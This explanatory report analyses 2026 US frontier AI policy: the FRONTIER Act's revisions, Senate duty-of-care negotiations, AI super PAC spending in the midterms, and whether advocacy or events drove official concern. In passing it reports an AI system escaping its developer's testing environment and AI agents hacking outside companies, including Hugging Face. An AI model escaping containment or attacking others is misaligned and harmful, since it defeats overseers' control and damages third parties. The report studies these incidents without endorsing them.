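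In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that similar federal duties would replace them and state attorneys general would help enforce those duties. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

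Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake". That week ARI had started running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

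Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows that the new preemption clause covered transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. This preemption was narrower but would have been permanent, because the sponsors had dropped the three-year limit. The bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

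In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the revisions. Carson's main remaining complaint was that the bill would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market of private verifiers would take years to set up. He also objected that developers could release a dangerous model if they judged that its benefits outweighed the risk.

There is good evidence that outside groups influenced this revision. Both texts are public, the groups raised their objections between the two versions, and the sponsors acknowledged listening to them. *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, attributes the narrower preemption to seven weeks of feedback from stakeholders. In the same release, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI praised the sponsors for "taking feedback seriously", and Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that studies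 AI auditing, described "substantial engagement". Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

A press release that collects praise for a bill will present everyone involved favourably, and "stakeholders" may include AI companies. Nobody has publicly matched a particular clause to a particular group. Events also played a part, since another cosponsor, Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The escape could explain why the sponsors wanted stricter incident reporting, but probably not why they chose to preempt fewer state laws. The groups' objections are the more likely cause of that change.

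### What the senators were discussing

The Senate talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). On 30 July, Klobuchar promised to advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026).

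The bill's terms became public on 11 September, through aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A later Reuters story, carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), said the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

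The bill would also let the government block the release of certain models, let companies challenge that decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators had yet to settle how strong the blocking power would be and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing. Cruz said he was working with her and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a narrower aim than most of the advocacy groups had.

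### Scoring the coalition's demands

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 19 other organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders the letter described in the first section. They called its three demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal law, so a negotiator could not assume they would accept less.

If the coalition's position on each demand counts as 1, the preference attainment formula given earlier produces a score of 1 for a demand the senators met, 0.5 for one they partly met and 0 for one they did not meet.

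| Demand | Reported Senate terms | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | A duty of care and a power to block models, but no reported plan for government to write the standards | Partly met | 0.5 |
| Mandatory independent evaluations | Testing under discussion, but no agreement on who would do it | Partly met | 0.5 |
| A federal minimum that states can exceed | Federal law would override state AI laws | Unmet | 0 |

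The coalition's overall score is the average:

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33

The score depends heavily on the second row, where the senators had not reached an agreement. It would have risen to 0.5 if they had settled on mandatory tests by independent evaluators, and fallen to about 0.17 if they had let companies test themselves. The average also treats the three demands as equally important, although ARI had spent more than a year fighting preemption of state laws. Counting that demand twice gives a score of 0.25.

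The senators' terms were also only a draft. After the talks stalled, there were still no federal standards or compulsory evaluations, but states remained free to pass their own laws. If that freedom earns half a point, the coalition scores about 0.17. A group that cared mainly about protecting state laws might give it the full point, which would raise the score to 0.33, the same as under the Senate's terms. By this measure, the coalition lost little or nothing when the bill stalled.

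OpenAI's June blueprint proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Senate's terms, OpenAI would have scored a full point for preemption and the coalition nothing. OpenAI's higher score is no better as proof of influence, because Cruz had been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, a year before the company published its blueprint.

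A three-level scale can also miss real influence. Both versions of the House bill left states free to pass some AI laws but not others, so both would score 0.5 on the third demand, even though the difference between them is the only change for which there is good evidence of advocates' influence.

### What connects the groups to the Senate terms

The letter cannot have produced terms that Reuters had reported five days earlier. Those terms may well have influenced the letter, since by 14 September reporters had identified the dispute over testing and the plan to override state laws, and the coalition's letter took a position on both. The letter could still have influenced later drafts, but the talks stalled within two weeks and there is no later text to compare.

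The groups could have influenced the senators before September. ARI probably had little trouble reaching Klobuchar, one of the three negotiators, through her former chief of staff, Douglass Calidas. There is no public evidence that they discussed this bill. Klobuchar's demand for testing with government experts is the closest match to what the coalition wanted, but she could have taken that idea from CAISI's existing agreements with developers. Even if she listened to ARI, the group had not persuaded the negotiators to leave state laws alone.

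Anthropic has the best-documented role of any outside organisation. In late July, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to a deal but put it on hold because of disagreements with the company, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court injunctions that could stop a model's release. It also wanted the bill to require public disclosures about AI risks, as many safety groups do.

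By September the terms let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. This looks like a concession to Anthropic, which had objected earlier, but the July draft is not public and may already have included a role for the courts. Comparing the two drafts would settle the matter. Either way, Anthropic demonstrated more influence by putting the Senate deal on hold with its objections than a coalition did with a letter that arrived after the terms were public.

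IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (2026) reports another explanation from people close to the talks, who said the bill was motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction. His warning probably made the bill more urgent, but it can't have started the negotiations, because Klobuchar had announced the bill more than a month before he resigned.

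### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September the bill's supporters hoped to introduce it within about a week. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that the committee would not act on the bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

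The parties disagreed about how much power to give the federal government and how much to take from the states. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that she had raised concerns publicly on 9 September. She wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Cruz could not reach 60 votes with Republicans alone, and other Democrats might have followed Cantwell.

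Her position was close to the coalition's, but she stated it a week before the groups sent their letter, and she had helped lead the fight against preemption in 2025. She had little need of their encouragement, so her stance is weak evidence that they stiffened Democratic resistance.

Republicans had reasons of their own to hesitate. President Trump opposed new restrictions and dismissed the alarm about AI as a hoax. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Thune called the Senate bill the right approach but doubted it would make progress, and John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September. A Republican who supported the bill would therefore have risked a quarrel with the president over legislation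 the House was unlikely to take up.

The election calendar made a compromise even harder. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

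The disagreement over the bill's contents was probably the immediate cause of the stall. Trump's opposition gave Republicans less reason to resolve it, and the approaching election left them little time. Lack of time was only a partial cause, since the senators had missed earlier chances. Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Trump's opposition was also only a partial cause, since Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after his remarks in mid-September.

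Smaller proposals also faced obstacles. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control, using a procedure that any one senator can block by objecting. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session as well. Around the end of September, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

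### The plans for the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. By 4 December there were three competing plans for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table shows each plan's score against the September letter, with the MONITOR Act's approval requirement counted as a binding standard.

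| Plan | Sponsors | Federal safety standards | Who would evaluate models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government sets them | Government staff inside the companies | 1 |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Models need approval before release | Independent verification organisations | 1 |
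| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | None that are binding | Independent verification organisations | 0.67 |

The SAFE AI Act goes beyond the letter in one respect, because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

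These scores are far higher than the 0.33 for the Senate's September terms, but the coalition did not necessarily persuade anyone in between. The September terms came from two Republicans and a Democrat who had to agree with one another, while the December plans came almost entirely from Democrats, who had just won control of Congress and could start from what they wanted.

Trahan's three versions allow a fairer comparison because she worked on all of them. Her June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The July bill preempted fewer state laws, but permanently, and the December version leaves stronger state laws alone. She moved towards ARI's position after ARI advertised in her state, but she had also lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, who is still talking to her but is not formally a sponsor of the new version. He may have wanted preemption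 more than she did, in which case it would have disappeared when he left, whatever the advocates did. Messages between the two offices about the preemption clause would help to show which explanation is right.

In the House, Beyer, George Whitesides of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas are starting a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But any bill will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards lighter rules. If he is right, any final law may look more like the Senate's September terms than the December plans.

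None of the frontier AI bills had become law by early December 2026. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and does not regulate the development of frontier models.

The executive branch acted sooner on one of the coalition's demands, without a vote in Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Counting this as half a point raises the coalition's score under existing policy from 0.17 to 0.33, the same as its score under the Senate's terms.

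## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

The 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of Congress. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put AI super PACs' spending on the elections at $79 million, spread over races for 68 congressional seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Some of the money came from executives who wanted light regulation, and some from people who wanted much more regulation.

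A super PAC's influence on an election is not much easier to assess than an organisation's influence on a bill that stalls in committee. An election has a clear winner, but a super PAC chooses which candidates to back and usually picks people who would have won without its help.

### Donors and tactics

Leading the Future, the industry network, started in August 2025. It said it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those who held the industry back (Fortune, 2025). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records $80.8 million for the network's super PACs, including the $75 million from these four people. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had planned to give another $25 million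 but withdrew the offer, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

The Leading the Future network buys advertising for Democrats through a committee called Think Big and for Republicans through American Mission. In October it added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. It also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

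Public First, which supports AI regulation, copied the arrangement of one arm for each party. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) leads the Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the Republican arm. Six Anthropic employees gave the group's super PACs $3.2 million, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, as Citation Needed's *Public First* shows.

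Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, so other donors could have covered the transfer. But if Anthropic's gift paid for staff and issue advertising, it left more of the other donors' money free for elections, so the gift could have increased election spending despite the condition.

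Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that Democratic organisers founded with backing from tech workers, had less than $400,000 in its super PAC at the end of June. By mid-October it had raised $11.7 million, including money for its 501(c)(4). Some individuals gave to candidates directly. One of them, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he got involved because a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might frighten politicians into silence.

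Curi reported an analysis that put pro-safety spending at $48 million by mid-October, including money from individual donors. Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $37.6 million by the latest count. The two figures cover different things, and neither includes all nonprofit spending on issue advertising. Still, industry did not outspend the advocates in this election by nearly as wide a margin as it did in lobbying, and may not have outspent them at all.

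The groups also differed on whether to mention AI. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on it. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the advertisements from Leading the Future and Public First "largely avoided the very issue they're trying to influence". Voters persuaded by these advertisements may not have known that they had anything to do with AI, so a candidate's victory was weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy.

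### Why win rates mislead

By July both networks had excellent records. According to CNBC, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. Rates of 96% and 91% would be impressive if the networks had picked their candidates at random. A fairer measure subtracts the wins that would have happened anyway:

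extra wins = actual wins − expected wins without the money

Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning. It can expect 19.6 wins without spending anything, so winning all 20 is only 0.4 more wins than expected. If another super PAC backs ten candidates with even chances and wins seven races, its win rate is only 70%, but it has two more wins than expected.

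The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows how much the choice of races affects a win rate. A spokesman said that Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If its candidates had each had an even chance in those 18 races, at least ten would have won about 41% of the time.

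The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results. White calls a race competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as only leaning towards one party. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns in these 12 races and $28.3 million on winning ones. Two of the four races still open that day also went against candidates with industry support, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Aaron Flint in Montana, which would bring the total to 11 losses in 14 races.

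Most of the money spent on the losing side did not come from AI groups. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning. In White's descriptions of the nine losses, only about $7.1 million is attributed to AI groups, including nearly $1 million from Public First. The headline figures are good evidence that crypto spending failed, but they provide little evidence about AI groups' spending.

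The table lists the main spending by Leading the Future, Public First and Guardrails Alliance on close general-election races, using figures from White, Sataua and Citation Needed. The groups spent some of this money, such as the sums for Laurie Buckhout and Rhett Marques, to win primaries.

| Group | Race | Spending | Candidate it favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
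| Leading the Future | Montana 1st | $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Florida 25th | $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Public First | Florida 25th | $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th | $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D), by opposing his rival | Won |
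| Public First | Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Guardrails Alliance | North Carolina 1st | $612,000 | Don Davis (D), by opposing his rival | Won |

Leading the Future won one of its four races and Public First won two of its four, but there were too few races for the difference to be meaningful. The candidate's party predicted the results far better. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result in eight of the nine rows. The exception is Ricketts, a Republican who defeated an independent. Another AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

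Public First looks worse than its rival when measured by dollars instead of races. At least $15 million of its $23.3 million, nearly two-thirds, supported candidates who will not be in the next Congress, compared with at least $7.7 million of Leading the Future's $37.6 million, or about a fifth. But like a win rate, this comparison favours Leading the Future because it put so much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so the general election was a weak test of what AI money can do.

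### Alex Bores in New York

The main exception was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him and nothing opposing any other candidate in the midterms. Public First spent $13.2 million to help him, and other pro-regulation groups brought the total on his side to about $19 million. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

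Leading the Future may not have caused Bores's defeat. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that observers had expected Lasher to win anyway. Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Together with the industry's spending, that came to about $18 million, against $19 million on Bores's side, so the two sides' advertising may largely have offset each other.

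The public polls that might have shown whether the advertisements were moving voters came from the two networks running the advertisements. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March, when the two networks had spent only $2.55 million, each gave a reporter a poll suggesting that its own campaign was working. Public First's poll showed Bores ahead, and Leading the Future's did not. Independent polls taken before and after each burst of advertising would be much better evidence.

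Even if the industry's money defeated Bores, it changed policy very little. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". The seat still went to a likely vote for regulation, but the advocates lost a specialist who might have led on the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

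### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina than it spent supporting any other candidate. Graham took over her brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July, after he died, and won the Republican runoff in August with President Trump's endorsement. She was the heavy favourite for November, in a state where Democrats had not won a Senate election since 1998, according to Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026).

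In an August debate Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, started calling her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that a Democratic group told voters in an advertisement that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". A poll on 28 October had both candidates at 48%. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

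The industry's money may have hurt Graham, the candidate it was meant to help, by giving Andrews evidence for her attack. To decide the race, this effect would have had to move about 2.2% of voters from Graham to Andrews, which is possible but a lot for one issue. Graham had also openly supported data centres, so Andrews could have used the nickname without the donations.

Andrews had other advantages, including the $10.8 million she had raised by the end of June, according to News From The States. In Semafor's *‘A path to victory’*, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said people were "outraged" at how long the war had lasted and that he expected it to matter in November. When Andrews described what voters wanted, she listed the cost of living, the war, health care and special interests alongside data centres.

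Building the Future also began advertising only in mid-October, when Graham's support was already falling, so its spending may have followed the decline instead of causing it. An analyst could look for a separate effect by comparing South Carolina's swing to Democrats with the swing in similar states that had little AI money, and by checking whether the swing was larger in counties with a proposed data centre.

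### The Democratic wave and anger over data centres

The first comparison gives little support to the idea that AI money cost Graham her seat. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent just $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists only crypto money. Candidates with other rich supporters also did badly. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that several of the best-known candidates backed by crypto super PACs lost. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) adds Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and two billionaires who lost their own races. A national swing against Republicans explains all of these results.

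Anger over data centres may have contributed to that swing. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says the anger helped to shape several key races. The best evidence of it comes from ballot measures, in which people voted on data centres directly and without party labels. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

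It is much harder to show that people chose their member of Congress for this reason. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cited in June, found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Members' attitudes to data centres also differ by party, which makes voters' reasons harder to separate. On Newsweek's scale, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who disliked data centres would therefore usually have voted the same way as one who disliked the war.

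A vote against a data centre does not show support for safety tests on frontier models, because the voter might be worried about electricity bills and not care what the computers inside are doing. The result gave advocates a more sympathetic Congress, but they can claim little of the credit.

### Influence without winning

Election spending can also influence politicians who are never targeted. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill has to think about how likely an attack is and how much it would hurt. If $8 million of advertisements against Bores persuades 20 others to stay quiet, the industry has gained far more than one seat. The threat can work even if the advertisements did not change the result, as long as other politicians believe they did.

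The AI industry's super PACs follow a model set by the crypto industry. After Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts", and many in Congress seem to have believed it. His return in 2026, despite the $64 million the industry spent, makes a similar threat from AI companies less convincing. This is especially so because the same strategist, Josh Vlasto, works for both the crypto and AI networks.

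There are few signs that the threat silenced candidates on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described those calling for safety rules as "far from silenced" after the New York primary. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat with support from Guardrails Alliance, called for a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI. But these examples include only people who spoke up, and a politician who quietly dropped a bill would leave no public trace. Researchers could look for such cases by checking whether legislators in vulnerable seats sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025 than colleagues in safe seats.

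Leading the Future's activity also helped the other side raise money. Eliosoff said that the group's early activity was why he started giving, and Public First Action's organisers attributed their fundraising to a backlash against attacks on pro-regulation candidates, according to Axios. Eliosoff's account supports their explanation, though groups like to describe their fundraising as a popular uprising. A legislator who wrote an AI bill after June 2026 could expect industry attacks, but could also hope for the kind of help Bores received.

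It is uncertain whether that promise emboldened anyone. Public First spent nearly $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who now sponsors the SAFE AI Act, the most demanding of the December plans for frontier AI. This sequence is consistent with the money having influenced her, but Public First may have chosen her because she already held these views. It also spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who dismissed extinction scenarios as science fiction in 2023. A change in either politician's position after the spending would be better evidence of influence than their present views.

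The threat of campaign spending changes a politician's behaviour only if the politician can escape it by giving way. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor but later sponsored a bill to keep their costs off household electricity bills. ARI's PAC had given him money. According to Rouhandeh, groups sceptical of AI still spent more against him than against any other candidate. Other Republicans may conclude that moving towards the advocates will not protect them.

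Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain goodwill than to win elections. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a solidly Democratic New York district. If the spending had any effect, it probably gave the group a better chance of being heard when Congress considers AI. Evidence of that influence would appear in meetings, amendments and votes from 2027.

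### How each side reads the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. The candidate on whom the industry spent the most did lose, and the next Congress will contain more people who want regulation. But Public First was counting a Democratic victory as its own, although its Republican candidates lost in Alabama and Florida and the candidate on whom it spent the most had lost in June. Bores told The Intercept that the fight over his candidacy had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That is plausible, though he also has a reason to believe his defeat achieved something.

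In October, before the vote, Leading the Future argued that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about it should be building a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. By that standard, having allies in both parties matters more than losing a few races. The network still had just over $20 million to spend. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

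Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, had set a test of whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would understand that as a central reason for their defeat. Graham's loss meets the first condition if her support for data centres counts as opposing regulation. The second depends on what other politicians come to believe, so advocates have a strong incentive to promote the "Data Center Darline" explanation whether or not it is true.

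## Whether advocacy caused official concern or followed it

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, believes that a few rich donors paid for voters' hostility to AI. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of nonprofits, researchers and writers funded by effective altruists. If he is right, officials who worry about AI are reacting to a publicity campaign, either directly or because it influenced their voters. Advocates reply that officials became concerned when AI systems began doing worrying things.

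### The case against the donors

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a map with hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

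The case that advocacy caused official concern is stronger than it first appears, because the money also reached people whom officials regard as independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. People from the programmes they funded found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A senator who hears the same warning from a professor, a company researcher and her own aide may think she has three independent opinions, when all three owe their careers to the same few grants. The 2023 dispute over funded fellows was about one part of this network.

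In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) extended the charge to organisations that publish warnings about AI with backing from Anthropic's allies. In journalism, the Tarbell Center, which pays for reporting fellowships and publishes the newsletter Transformer, has taken money from EA-linked donors.

More recently the groups have started paying to reach the public directly. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of a popular science show drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, justified this approach by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public". Sacks could fairly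 use that remark against him, since the groups would not need to pay for videos if most people already shared their fear.

The administration took up the same theme in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026) describes in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy.

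A memo then began circulating in the White House, claiming that effective altruism (EA) had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and naming Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the builders. A political adviser outside the White House wrote it with Trump in mind, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Much of the memo concerns shrimp welfare, veganism and abortion, which have no bearing on whether anyone manufactured a fear of AI. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

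### Checking the figures

The $1 billion total is plausible. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on the risks of future AI by October 2023, and it kept giving. But Roytburg doesn't break down the total, and most of the field's money pays for research. Open Philanthropy's grants also included a reported $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. If direct advocacy gets about 2.5% of the total, as the former Center for AI Policy employee estimated, it gets $25 million. His full range puts it between $10 million and $150 million. Even the top of that range, spread over a decade, is less than the $180 million or more that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms.

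The estimate is rough, and research can persuade people too. The estimate also predates the election money. Public First Action had raised $80 million by June 2026, a quarter of it from Anthropic, so Sacks could make a stronger case about money today than when he made the charge.

Bankman-Fried fits the theory poorly. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he gave nothing in the years when AI became a political issue. The Future of Life Institute's influencer budget is also small. At $100,000 a month, the institute would take more than four years to spend what Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham.

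Sacks's main evidence that the money worked was an international comparison. In China, 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The figures match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos had asked the same question in late 2021, when 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. The gap was therefore 43 points a year before ChatGPT and 44 points in 2024. Americans had become slightly more positive in between, while the advocacy groups were multiplying. (Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole, which probably exaggerates the gap in both years.)

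Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks claimed. He also argued, correctly, that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it. But donors could still have caused officials' concern, even if the belief they spread was correct.

### The case for events

The opposing explanation starts with what AI systems did in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Over the summer, AI agents hacked outside companies in several incidents. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball writes that one of these, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems, set off that autumn's demands for safety rules. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its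 own staff's security concerns months earlier.

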